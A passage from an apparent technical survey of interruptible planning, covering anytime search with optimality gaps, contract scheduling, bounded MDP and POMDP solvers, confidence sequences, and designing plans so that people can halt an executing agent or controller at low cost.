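| Elevator-12 | 98.6% | 76.0% | 21.4% |

At a weight of 2, the searches on Psr-46 and Elevator-12 found no plan until relatively late. The Elevator-12 run lasted nine and a half minutes, so a person could have waited several minutes and received only a lower bound. A higher weight helped on both problems but hurt on Freecell-3. There, the whole run at a weight of 2, including the proof of optimality, took under two and a half minutes. At a weight of 5, the search expanded more than 35 million nodes over 37 minutes and ran out of memory without finding a plan. Hansen and Zhou conclude that some trial and error in choosing the weight is unavoidable. That is awkward for a planner that people may halt on a problem it hasn't seen before.

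With a suitable weight, making A* interruptible adds little work. At a weight of 2, Anytime Weighted A* expanded at most 1.1% more nodes than A* on these problems. It also used less memory on all of them, because once it has an incumbent it can discard nodes that A* would store. On Blocks-8 it stored about 41,000 nodes, compared with 426,000 for A*.

For problems limited by memory, Hansen and Zhou adapted recursive best-first search, which stores only the current path and the alternatives branching off it. When the search abandons a region, it deletes the nodes there but keeps the lowest f among them, so it can still report a valid lower bound. But it has to regenerate deleted nodes, which makes it too slow for problems where many routes lead to the same state, including Hansen and Zhou's planning problems.

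### Newer anytime searches

Searches in the A* family can get stuck in a region where the heuristic is low but the goal isn't close, such as a large room whose far wall is next to the goal but has no door. They tend to explore nearly the whole room before trying the exit behind them. *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping a separate list of open nodes for each depth (the number of actions from the start). In each round, the algorithm expands one more node at every depth it has already explored, then expands the same total number of nodes at each new depth it adds. Because it keeps returning to early decisions, it can leave by the exit without first searching the rest of the room.

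Lemons and colleagues compared rectangle search with ARA* and other anytime searches on seven families of problems, with a five-minute limit. A version that adds one new depth per round did best on every sliding-tile puzzle, while a version that adds 500 did best on pancake-sorting problems and on the harder cost model of a robot-vacuum problem. ARA* was best at finding routes on grid maps, where rectangle search wasted effort on rooms near the start.

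Rectangle search prunes with an admissible heuristic, so its last plan is optimal if it runs to the end. If someone halts it earlier, the published algorithm returns a plan but no gap. *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search* (Thomas, Wissow and colleagues, 2026) adds a second list of the same open nodes, sorted by f, so that the program can read off the floor at any time. The same addition works for any anytime search. In the paper, the search stops once the floor proves that the plan is within a factor chosen by the user, but a person who halts the search could also use the floor to calculate the gap.

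Two versions of the search were tested on 100 instances of the 15-tile puzzle. One expands nodes in the usual rectangle order. The other spends every second expansion on the node with the lowest f, to raise the lower bound on the optimal cost. The second version was faster under two of the three cost models when the plan had to be within 30% of the optimum, but the first was faster under all three when 70% was close enough. Raising the bound doesn't directly improve the plan, so an interruptible planner has to make the same trade-off without knowing how much time it has.

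*Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) addresses the same tension. Ordinary focal search considers only open nodes whose f is within a chosen factor of the floor, and it can expand many nodes without raising the floor. The probabilistic version makes some of its choices at random so that the floor keeps rising. Its anytime form beat every other algorithm tested on a variant of the travelling salesperson problem, but the randomness helped less on pancake sorting, where focal search already raises the floor quickly.

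Admissible heuristics are hard to design for large problems. Multi-Heuristic A* partly avoids this difficulty by using several inadmissible heuristics alongside an admissible one to guide the search, but the user must specify in advance how far from optimal the plan may be. *A-MHA* (2025) turns Multi-Heuristic A* into an anytime algorithm that finds a rough plan quickly and then improves it.

General-purpose planners often provide no bound on how far a plan is from optimal. LAMA, a standard reference planner, finds a first plan with a greedy search and then improves it with a series of weighted A* searches at decreasing weights. This is similar to ARA*, but LAMA's heuristics can overestimate, so neither the weight nor the lowest f gives such a bound.

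Even a first plan can be hard to find. In *Base Strategy Still Matters*, Thayer, Lemons and Seipp (2026) gave several planners 15 minutes per task on a large benchmark and counted how many tasks each planner found any plan for. LAMA solved 878. Triangle search, a predecessor of rectangle search, solved 688 with one of LAMA's heuristics and none of its other refinements, and plain greedy search with that heuristic solved 605. Triangle search solved 96 tasks that LAMA did not, so no planner in the comparison could be relied on to always have a plan to return.

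### Making a contract planner interruptible

Russell and Zilberstein get around a contract planner's fixed running time by running it for 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, and keeping the result of the last finished run.

The run of length 2^k ends after 1 + 2 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 seconds, and the next run ends at 2^(k+2) − 1 seconds. Between those times, the elapsed time is less than 4 × 2^k, so the last finished run is always more than a quarter as long as the elapsed time. The worst moment to halt is just before a run ends. For example, the 8-second run ends at 15 seconds and the 16-second run at 31, so a person who halts the planner at 30.9 seconds gets the plan from the 8-second run.

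If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the guaranteed factor is *a*²/(*a* − 1). Doubling gives the smallest factor, 4, while tripling and growing by 50% both give 4.5. Faster growth makes the wait for the next result too long, and slower growth uses too much time on earlier runs.

Zilberstein et al. proved that no schedule on a single processor can beat 4, however irregular its runs. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, give a proof for any number of processors, which is short when there is only one. Let S_k be the total length of the first k runs, and let r be the factor that the schedule guarantees. Each run should be longer than the last, since a shorter one would add nothing. Run k has length S_k − S_(k−1), and just before run k + 1 ends, the elapsed time is S_(k+1). The guarantee therefore requires

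S_(k+1) ≤ r (S_k − S_(k−1)).

Write q_k for the growth ratio S_(k+1)/S_k. Dividing by S_k gives

q_k ≤ r (1 − 1/q_(k−1)).

Suppose the ratio fails to fall at some step, so q_k ≥ q_(k−1). Replacing q_(k−1) with q_k can only raise the right-hand side, so q ≤ r (1 − 1/q) for q = q_k, which rearranges to r ≥ q²/(q − 1). That fraction is at least 4, because q² − 4(q − 1) = (q − 2)², which can't be negative. If instead the ratio falls forever, it approaches a limit that satisfies the same inequality, so r is at least 4 in this case too.

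With m processors, the best factor is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and it approaches 1 as m grows.

The factor measures computing time. A planner whose answers barely improve after the first few seconds loses very little quality if it gets only a quarter of the time, and a processor four times as fast makes up the loss. The analysis also assumes that every run starts from scratch, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can reuse work from one run in the next, which would reduce the penalty.

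### What a prediction of the halting time is worth

The factor of 4 assumes that the planner has no information about when it will be halted. Often the time could be estimated. For instance, a medical planning system might be queried shortly before a scheduled operation.

A planner that trusts a prediction of 60 seconds and runs one 60-second contract loses nothing if the prediction is right, but it has no plan if the halt comes at 59 seconds. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) shows how to benefit from a prediction without that risk. The method keeps the doubling schedule but scales it so that one run ends exactly at the predicted time. For a prediction of 60 seconds, the last runs are 7.5, 15 and 30 seconds long. A correct prediction then yields a plan from a 30-second run, a factor of 2 instead of 4, and the guarantee of 4 still holds if the prediction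 is wrong. No schedule that keeps this guarantee can do better than 2 when the prediction is correct.

This schedule is fragile, however. If the halt comes at 59 seconds, the 30-second run hasn't finished, so the planner returns the plan from its 15-second run, which is shorter than the halt time by a factor of almost 4. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every schedule with the ideal pair of guarantees, 2 and 4, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted halt time can cancel nearly all the benefit of the prediction.

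A more practical schedule finishes its big run a little before the predicted halt. If the planner aims for 54 seconds instead of 60, it has the plan from a 27-second run ready. The factor is 2.22 if the halt comes at 60, and it stays below 2.45 for any halt between 54 and 66. In Angelopoulos and Kamali's simulations, with errors of up to 10%, this 10% buffer gave an average factor of about 2.23. A 5% buffer gave 2.41 and a 30% buffer gave 2.85, so it helps to know how accurate the predictions are.

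Predictions of the halt time can take other forms, such as a short list of possible times, a probability distribution, or answers to yes-or-no questions. The table gives the best factor that a schedule can achieve in every case if the information is correct, while still guaranteeing a factor of 4 if it is wrong. For the distribution, the factor compares averages.

| Information about the halt | Factor if correct |
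|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One exact time | 2 |
| Two possible times | 2.83 |
| Three possible times | 3.17 |
| A probability distribution | 2.77 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 2.83 |
| Three yes-or-no answers | 2.18 |

The schedules that use yes-or-no answers most efficiently are fragile too, since one wrong answer can raise the factor back to 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali also give a more tolerant schedule, which guarantees a factor of about 2.46 with ten answers even if one is wrong. Errors in a predicted distribution can do less harm. For the distribution that is hardest to plan for, the 2024 paper proves that a small prediction error causes only a small loss.

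*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) gives ways to choose among the infinitely many schedules that guarantee an acceleration ratio of 4. One picks the schedule that stays closest, across the whole range of prediction errors, to the best schedule one could choose if the halting time were known and the guarantee still had to hold. Another optimizes the average over the worst outcomes, and the user sets what share of outcomes that includes. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) covers predictions that change while the schedule is running, and gives an efficient way to recompute the best schedule whenever a run ends and a later halting time is forecast.

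### Which planners can report a gap

To report a proven gap, a planner needs an incumbent, an admissible heuristic, and a record of the lowest f among the nodes it has reached but not expanded. Beam search lacks this record because it searches the graph one depth at a time, keeps only a fixed number of promising nodes at each depth, and discards the rest, which may include the route to the best plan.

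| Planner | Plan if halted | Proven limit on its error |
|---|---|---|
| A* | None until the search ends | Zero at the end; only a floor before that |
| Weighted A* | None until the search ends | The factor w |
| Anytime Weighted A*, ARA* | Best so far, once there is one | A gap that shrinks over time |
| Rectangle search | Best so far, once there is one | A gap, if the program also tracks the lowest f |
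| Beam search | None until it reaches a goal | None |
| LAMA | Best so far, once there is one | None |
| Contract planner with doubling runs | Result of the last finished run | Only what the contract planner itself supplies |

Learned heuristics are a borderline case because a network that estimates remaining cost may guide a search very well but will usually overestimate now and then. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025) discusses a limit on A\*'s error that holds even for inadmissible heuristics. The limit depends on the heuristic's total inconsistency along an optimal path, meaning how much more the estimate drops from step to step than the steps cost. A halted planner doesn't know the optimal path, so it can't compute this limit for the plan it returns. The paper also bounds the expected error over many problems, but that bound is of little use for judging any one plan. A designer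 who wants both speed and an optimality gap can apply Hansen and Zhou's division of labour, using the network to choose which node to expand and a weaker admissible heuristic to prune nodes and provide the lower bound.

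## Error bounds when the outcomes of actions are uncertain

The searches described so far assume that each action has one known result, so the planner can produce a fixed list of actions for the robot to follow. That list can fail if, for example, a door on the route might be locked. The robot then needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet, such as "go through the door if it opens, and otherwise take the ramp". A planner can still keep lower and upper bounds on the value of the best policy, but uncertain outcomes can make those bounds wrong in several additional ways.

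The standard model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability for each next state that an action could lead to. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A common question is how likely the best policy is to reach a goal state. Write v(s) for that probability from state s. It equals 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Everywhere else,

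v(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The value of a state is therefore the average value of the states that its best action leads to. A policy may base its actions on the whole history, but Haddad and Monmege (2016) show in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that for reaching a goal, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state does just as well.

Value iteration is the usual way to compute these numbers. It starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state. After n rounds, each state's number is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so the numbers rise toward the true values. Programs commonly stop when a round changes no number by more than a small threshold.

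### Slow progress and closeness

Suppose a robot is sending a message over a bad radio link. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and a failed attempt changes nothing. If the robot keeps trying, it will eventually succeed with probability 1. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives 0.001 after one round. With a stopping threshold of 0.002, it stops there and reports a success probability of 0.001.

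A smaller threshold makes the problem harder to notice but does not remove it. After n rounds the estimate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the remaining error is always 999 times the last change. For another planning problem the factor could be a million, and we cannot tell which factor applies from the size of the last change.

Most real tools would get this example right, because they first look for states where success is certain or impossible. Haddad and Monmege give an example that this check doesn't settle. It has 21 states in a row, and the process starts in the middle and stops at either end. From the middle, it is equally likely to move one step left or right. From any other state, it is equally likely to move one step further out or return to the middle. By symmetry, the probability that it finishes at the left end is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker,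 stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.000977. When they made the threshold relative to the size of the number, PRISM ran for 780 rounds and returned 0.198. PRISM reported that the iteration had converged and gave no warning.

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, computes a second sequence alongside the first, starting at 1 in every state except those where the process has already failed for good. After n rounds, the upper number for a state is the highest probability of not having failed within n steps. The lower numbers never fall and the upper numbers never rise, and the true value always lies between them. For the radio robot, the interval after one round runs from 0.001 to 1, so the computation has established almost nothing. Narrowing it to a width of 0.002 takes 6,212 rounds. On the 21-state example, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds to report a probability between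 0.4995 and 0.5005.

Interval iteration closely resembles branch-and-bound. Each lower number has a policy that achieves it. That policy serves as the incumbent, and the upper number serves as the bound.

Upper bounds can get stuck above the true values. Suppose a robot can walk back and forth between two rooms or take a lift from either one, and the lift reaches the goal half the time and otherwise breaks down for good. The true value of each room is 0.5. But each room's upper bound starts at 1 and never falls, because walking to the other room always appears to be worth 1. Haddad and Monmege fix this by finding every group of states in which the robot could wander forever and merging each group into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In the example, the merged room keeps only the lift, so its upper bound drops to 0.5 in one round.

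The number of rounds also has a proven limit, which depends on the smallest probability in the model and on how many steps the process may need before it has a chance of ending. For the radio robot the limit is 6,212. For the 21-state example it is about 70,000, nearly seven times as many rounds as the computation needed.

A correct method can still have a faulty implementation. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention a published alternative whose pseudocode had an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They implemented interval iteration with a machine-checked proof that extends from the mathematics to the low-level code. Like SCIP's exact mode, their implementation rounds in the safe direction, and it ran about as fast as the best unverified tools.

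### Planning without seeing the state

The robot often can't observe the state directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The planner works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut through a door that is open with probability 0.5. Its camera reads the door correctly 80% of the time, and the first reading is "open", which raises the probability to 0.8. Trying the door is worth 10 if it is open and 0 if it is locked. Taking the ramp instead is worth 6 either way. Another camera reading subtracts 0.2 from the total value.

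Trying the door at once is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the best policy is worth at least 8. For an upper bound, the planner can use a relaxation in which the robot knows the door's true state before it moves. This relaxation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is 1.2 above the lower bound.

Now the planner expands the option of taking another reading. The camera will read "open" with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to 0.94, or "locked" with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The robot should try the door in the first case and take the ramp in the second. This policy is worth 0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 6 − 0.2 = 8.12, which is the new floor. Applying the relaxation at the two new beliefs gives a new ceiling of 9.0, so the gap falls to 0.88.

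*Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* describes this general scheme, in which a planner computes bounds at the leaves of a search tree and carries them back to the starting belief. It credits Satia and Lave (1973) with showing that a finite search can make the gap between the bounds as small as the user wants if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) made the scheme much more efficient. Its algorithm, HSVI, stores bounds so that work on one belief can improve the bounds on others. A fixed policy's value at a belief is an average of its values in the individual states, weighted by their probabilities, so once the planner knows those values, it has a lower bound at every belief. Upper bounds at two beliefs also give an upper bound at any mixture of them, because the best value at the mixture is at most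 the same mixture of their best values. HSVI repeatedly searches forward from the starting belief, using the bounds to pick actions and observations where the remaining uncertainty matters most, and then updates the bounds on the way back. According to a follow-up paper, *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, it stops when the gap between the bounds at the starting belief is at most ε, and returns a policy within ε of optimal.

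SARSOP (2008) concentrates further on beliefs that a good policy would reach. Both algorithms scale poorly to large state spaces because they compute a complete belief at every node. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) shows that when later rewards count in full, the upper bound can also stick at 1, much as it did for the two rooms with a lift. Its algorithm periodically recomputes the upper bounds for all the beliefs in its search graph together, so that stuck bounds can fall.

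*DESPOT* (2016) performs well on much larger problems, with up to 10⁵⁶ states, by planning on a sample of scenarios. Each scenario fixes in advance how the chance events will turn out. DESPOT also uses branch-and-bound, but it searches only the sampled scenarios. In the door example, five scenarios drawn at a belief of 0.8 all have an open door about a third of the time. A planner that considered only those five would then value the shortcut at 10 with a gap of zero, although it is worth 8. To reduce such overfitting, DESPOT penalizes large policies, which can more easily fit accidents of the sample. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and is useful only if some small policy is close to optimal.

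### Monte Carlo tree search

Many planners give up proven bounds and rely on averages. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree by running simulations from the current state. In each one, it picks actions down the tree, draws each next state at random from the model, adds new states to the tree when it meets them, and credits the total reward to every action along the way. The best-known rule for picking actions, UCT, chooses the one with the highest

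average reward + c √(log N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried that action there, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions that the search has rarely tried. If someone halts the search, it can recommend the action with the best average so far. It therefore meets Dean and Boddy's requirement of some answer at any time, after one trial of each action at the root. But an average isn't a bound, and a branch the search has hardly visited may contain something much better or much worse. POMCP, the standard version for POMDPs, comes only with a proof that it finds the best action in the limit of unlimited simulations.

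Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, use the same kind of tree to compute bounds that are guaranteed to hold. Their planner adds up the probability of the futures it has sampled and assumes the best and the worst about the rest. Suppose total reward always lies between −10 and 10, and the sampled futures after some action carry 90% of the probability and contribute 6 to its value. The remaining 10% can contribute anything from −1 to 1, so the action is worth between 5 and 7. If another action can be worth at most 4, the planner can discard it. When only one action is left, the search can stop with proof that it is the best. The bounds hold however the planner chooses its samples, but it has to know the actual probabilities of states and observations, while ordinary tree search needs only a simulator.

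Barenboim and Indelman tested two ways of using these bounds. The first searches as POMCP does and uses the bounds only to choose the final action. It improved results on some small problems, but not on a larger one, Laser Tag. The second also uses the bounds to guide the search. It proved which action was best much faster, and the time it needed grew in proportion to the size of the problem. With a 15-step horizon, the second method scored 1.53 on a standard test in which an agent listens for a tiger behind two doors, while POMCP scored −5.59. On a navigation problem, it scored 61.2 and POMCP scored 68.5. Barenboim and Indelman attribute the lower score to caution, since the search has to consider extreme outcomes that matter for the proof but may not help within a short time limit.

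### Watching an interval and picking the moment

It takes less computation to estimate a policy's value from many simulated runs and report a 95% confidence interval. The usual interval contains the true value at least about 95% of the time if the number of runs is fixed in advance. That number isn't fixed when a person can halt the planner at any moment. The person may watch the interval and stop when it looks good, which is often when chance has pushed the estimate too high.

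Statisticians met the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers kept testing the data as patients came in. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how likely a false positive becomes within a given number of tests on binomial, normal and exponential data. With normal data and equally spaced tests, a nominal 5% error rate becomes about 8% after two tests and 14% after five. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten tests raise it to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. With no limit on the number of tests, the interval is certain to miss the true value eventually.

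McPherson also found that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Like a contract algorithm, this method needs the schedule in advance, so it works for a trial whose looks are planned.

A confidence sequence removes the need for one. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

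P(for every t, the true value lies in C_t) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary 95% interval satisfies a weaker condition: for every t, P(the true value lies in C_t) ≥ 1 − α. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the difference is whether "for every t" is inside the probability statement. When it is outside, each interval has its own 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors can fall at different times, so the chance of at least one error in the series can exceed 5%. Putting "for every t" inside the statement limits that chance to 5%.

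The guarantee therefore holds for any halting time. Let T be the moment somebody halts the planner. If the interval at T is wrong, then at least one interval in the series is wrong, which has probability at most α. This argument does not depend on how T is chosen. Howard and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if T is chosen with hindsight from the complete record. It would also hold if the planner itself chose T, for whatever reason.

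The price is a wider interval. For independent results of +1 or −1, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives

average ± 1.7 √((log log 2t + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t).

After 1,000 runs with α = 0.05, this bound is ±0.130, compared with ±0.062 for the ordinary interval. Their tighter versions stay within twice the ordinary width over a wide range of sample sizes. Doubling the width means the planner needs about four times as many runs for the same precision, which seems reasonable if people really can halt it whenever they like.

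Confidence sequences are harder to use inside a tree search, for two reasons. If the planner compares 20 policies and all the intervals must hold at once with 95% probability, each interval can have an error rate of only 0.25%. The search also changes its policy as it learns, so the running average mixes results from poor early policies and good later ones. The planner can avoid this second problem by running a separate batch of simulations for the policy it will return.

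### A small gap in a wrong model

All these bounds apply to values under the planner's model. This includes confidence sequences computed from simulated runs, because more simulation only narrows the interval around the model's value.

Suppose the door robot's camera is broken and always reads "open". Its readings carry no information, so the door is still open with probability 0.5, and trying it is worth 5. The planner still computes its bounds as if the camera were right 80% of the time. The table shows these bounds after one, two and three readings, leaving out the cost of readings already taken.

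| "Open" readings | Probability that the door is open, in the model | Floor | Ceiling | Gap | True value of trying the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 9.20 | 1.20 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 9.41 | 9.76 | 0.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9.85 | 9.94 | 0.09 | 5 |

The gap shrinks by more than 90%, but the plan is still just as bad. The ramp would have been worth 6. Someone who waited for a small gap before halting the planner would be more confident in the shortcut without having a better reason to take it.

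One response is to plan for a range of models. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) is a software package for MDPs whose transition probabilities are intervals instead of single numbers. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, apply the idea to Monte Carlo tree search. Their planner, CAR-MCTS, scores each policy by its value under the worst model in a given set. It extends Barenboim and Indelman's method to compute lower and upper bounds on the best worst-case value, and a user can stop it at any time and read both bounds.

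The experimenters tested CAR-MCTS on a 16 × 16 grid of ice with holes, where the agent slipped 5% of the time but the planners assumed higher rates. With an 11-step horizon, CAR-MCTS kept a nearly perfect score up to an assumed rate of 50%, while ordinary UCT got sharply worse as the assumed rate moved away from the true one. At 60%, CAR-MCTS also declined, because the set of models had become so large that planning for the worst of them made it too cautious. But the experimenters matched the size of the set to the model's error, which a designer can do only by knowing roughly how large that error is. All the wrong models in this test also overstated the danger, whereas the broken camera makes the robot overconfident.

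If the door robot's set of models includes one in which the camera is useless, the shortcut's worst-case value is 5, so the robot takes the ramp. If the designer considers only camera accuracies between 70% and 90%, three "open" readings give the shortcut a worst-case value of about 9.3, and the robot heads for a door that has an even chance of being locked.

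## Stopping a plan that is already being carried out

As the corridor robot example showed, an optimality gap bounds only how far a complete plan can be from optimal. If someone halts a system while it is acting, the system has carried out only part of its plan, and stopping there can have a bad result even if the complete plan is good.

### What it costs to stop after each step

Suppose an AI agent has to convert an online shop's customer records to a new format overnight. The shop loses $100 for every minute it is closed. The agent plans to close the shop (1 minute), convert the records in two batches (10 minutes each), install software that reads the new format (3 minutes) and reopen (1 minute). The 25-minute closure costs $2,500. The planner has proved that no other plan costs less, so the gap is zero.

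If someone halts the agent partway, the shop's staff can leave everything as it is, undo the changes or finish the job. Before the conversion starts, they only need to reopen the shop to undo the changes. After that, they have to restore a backup, which takes an hour.

| Last step completed | Leave as is, per hour | Undo | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Close the shop | $6,000 | $100 | $2,400 |
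| Convert the first batch | $6,000 | $6,000 | $1,400 |
| Convert the second batch | $6,000 | $6,000 | $400 |
| Install the new software | $6,000 | $6,000 | $100 |

None of the numbers in the last three columns affects the optimality gap, apart from the full $2,500 in the first row.

Once the first batch is done, finishing has a lower cost than undoing, so finishing is a good choice if the operator only wanted the server for something else. But if the operator has noticed that the conversion is scrambling addresses, finishing would scramble the rest, and the only remedy is to restore the backup. A fallback plan therefore shouldn't depend on the activity that people may want to stop. The stopping cost is the cost of the best such plan from the current state, shown here in the "Undo" column.

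The agent could instead rent a second server for $3,200 and convert a copy of the records while the shop stays open. It would then close the shop for 8 minutes to copy the latest changes and switch over, bringing the total cost to $4,000. If someone halts this plan before the switch, the shop can reopen on the old server within a minute, so the stopping cost never exceeds $100.

A planner that minimizes expected cost may prefer the first plan even if it accounts for the chance that people will halt it. The first plan costs $7,100 if it is halted after the first batch (11 minutes closed, then the backup). The second costs $3,900 if it is halted just before the switch (the server, six minutes closed and one minute to reopen). With these figures, the second plan has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a halt is above about 32%.

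People who want a low stopping cost can set a limit, such as $500. Branch-and-bound can treat this like any other constraint and discard each partial plan that passes through a state whose stopping cost exceeds the limit. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, not an established technique. The resulting optimality gap applies only to plans that respect the limit. In this example, the limit raises the cost of the optimal plan by $1,500. The planner doesn't need to predict when anyone will halt it. It also doesn't need the exact stopping cost of each state, because any known fallback plan that costs less than the limit is enough.

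Heavy industry has long had to plan its shutdowns. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so that an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Engineers therefore design the order of shutdown in advance, often so that a loss of power or signal automatically moves the plant toward a safe state. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, it doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

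### Keeping a fallback plan at every step

Control engineers can't always wait for an optimizer to finish, because the reactor or vehicle keeps running. A standard method is model predictive control, in which the controller measures the system's state, plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then repeats the process. In the usual design, each plan must end in a terminal set, a region of states in which a simple rule can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

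The terminal set gives the controller a fallback plan if someone halts the optimizer. After carrying out the first step of its current plan, the controller can delete that step and append one action from the simple rule. If the system has behaved as the model predicted, the new plan is feasible and requires no optimization.

The shifted plan also makes progress. Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of taking action u in state x, and let F(x) be a final charge for ending the plan in state x. A plan of N steps costs

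V = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + F(x_N).

The designer chooses F so that, for one more step under the simple rule,

ℓ(x_N, u_N) + F(x_(N+1)) ≤ F(x_N).

The shifted plan drops the first term of V and replaces F(x_N) with something no larger, so its total is at most V − ℓ(x₀, u₀). As long as ℓ is positive whenever the system is away from the target, the total keeps falling and the system approaches the target.

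This argument does not require an optimal plan. *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) established the result for nonlinear systems, where finding the true optimum in time is often impossible. Feasibility alone isn't quite enough. In the version given in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011), the controller must also never accept a plan with a higher cost than the shifted one. Close to the target, the plan's cost must not exceed F, which rules out large, pointless movements there.

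For example, a cart is 4 meters from its dock, and each step adds a penalty equal to the cart's distance from the dock when the step begins. The best plan moves 2 meters per step, for a total penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. Someone stops the optimizer when it has found only a plan to move 1 meter per step, which has a penalty of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, 67% more than the optimum. After one step, the rest of that plan has a penalty of 6, and the cart reaches the dock even if the optimizer never runs again. By contrast, a car that plans three seconds ahead with no terminal set may be at full speed just in front of a wall when its optimal plan ends.

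This fallback covers halting the optimizer, but the cart keeps moving toward the dock. If people may want to stop the cart itself, each plan has to end in a state where they can leave the cart. Fail-safe motion planners for road vehicles do this. In each cycle, the planner looks for the next stretch of driving and for an emergency maneuver that starts at the end of that stretch and brings the car to a safe standstill. The car enters the new stretch only if the planner has found both. Otherwise, the car carries out the emergency maneuver the planner already has.

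Always being able to stop safely limits how fast a car can drive. Suppose a car can see 40 meters of clear road, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v it needs 0.5v + v²/10 meters to stop, so it can drive at up to 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). In fog with 10 meters of visibility, the limit is 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). Standing still can also be unsafe, such as on a level crossing, so the planner has to exclude such places from those where a plan may end.

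The fallback also depends on the model. Earlier work found nonlinear systems in which arbitrarily small disturbances destroy the stability of a predictive controller. Pannocchia and colleagues prove that, under an added continuity condition, suboptimal control tolerates small disturbances and measurement errors, just as optimal control does. For larger disturbances, engineers can plan for the worst case, but such designs tend to be conservative. No designer can guarantee that real disturbances will stay within the assumed range, so every controller with limits on the state also needs a procedure for when it has no feasible plan.

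A solver that stops early may return a plan that slightly breaks a constraint. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) deals with this by tightening the constraints in advance. If the solver's error could be up to 10 centimeters on either side, a plan for a 3-meter lane would have to fit within 2.8 meters. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) instead checks that the planning problem has a solution from every state in a given set, and that every action the inexact solver could return from those states leads to a state in the set. If both hold, a controller that starts in the set always has a feasible problem to solve.

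Having a fallback plan doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, but according to figures that Perez cites, only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way. This is a reason to let a simple automatic system start the fallback when a halt order arrives.

### When the situation changes during planning

At 12:45 a planner has found a way to deliver a parcel for $20 on the one o'clock train, and has proved that no plan costs less than $18. It keeps searching for a plan that would save up to $2, and someone halts it at 12:55. The station is eight minutes away, so the parcel had to leave by 12:52, and nobody can now carry out the plan that the planner returns. The cheapest remaining option is a courier for $45.

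The lower bound of $18 is still correct, because time has only removed plans. But the incumbent can no longer be carried out, so the reported gap of $2 is wrong. The courier costs $27 more than the lower bound. If new options can appear, such as a delayed train, the lower bound can be wrong too. Branch-and-bound's guarantee requires a fixed problem and a search without side effects, and neither condition holds here.

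A planner can reduce the risk of returning a plan that is no longer valid by giving each plan an expiry time. *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that computes the latest time each action in a sequence could start. The earliest of these times is the deadline for starting the sequence. An interruptible planner could use such deadlines to return the best plan that is still valid. To do this, it should keep some plans that cost more but expire later.

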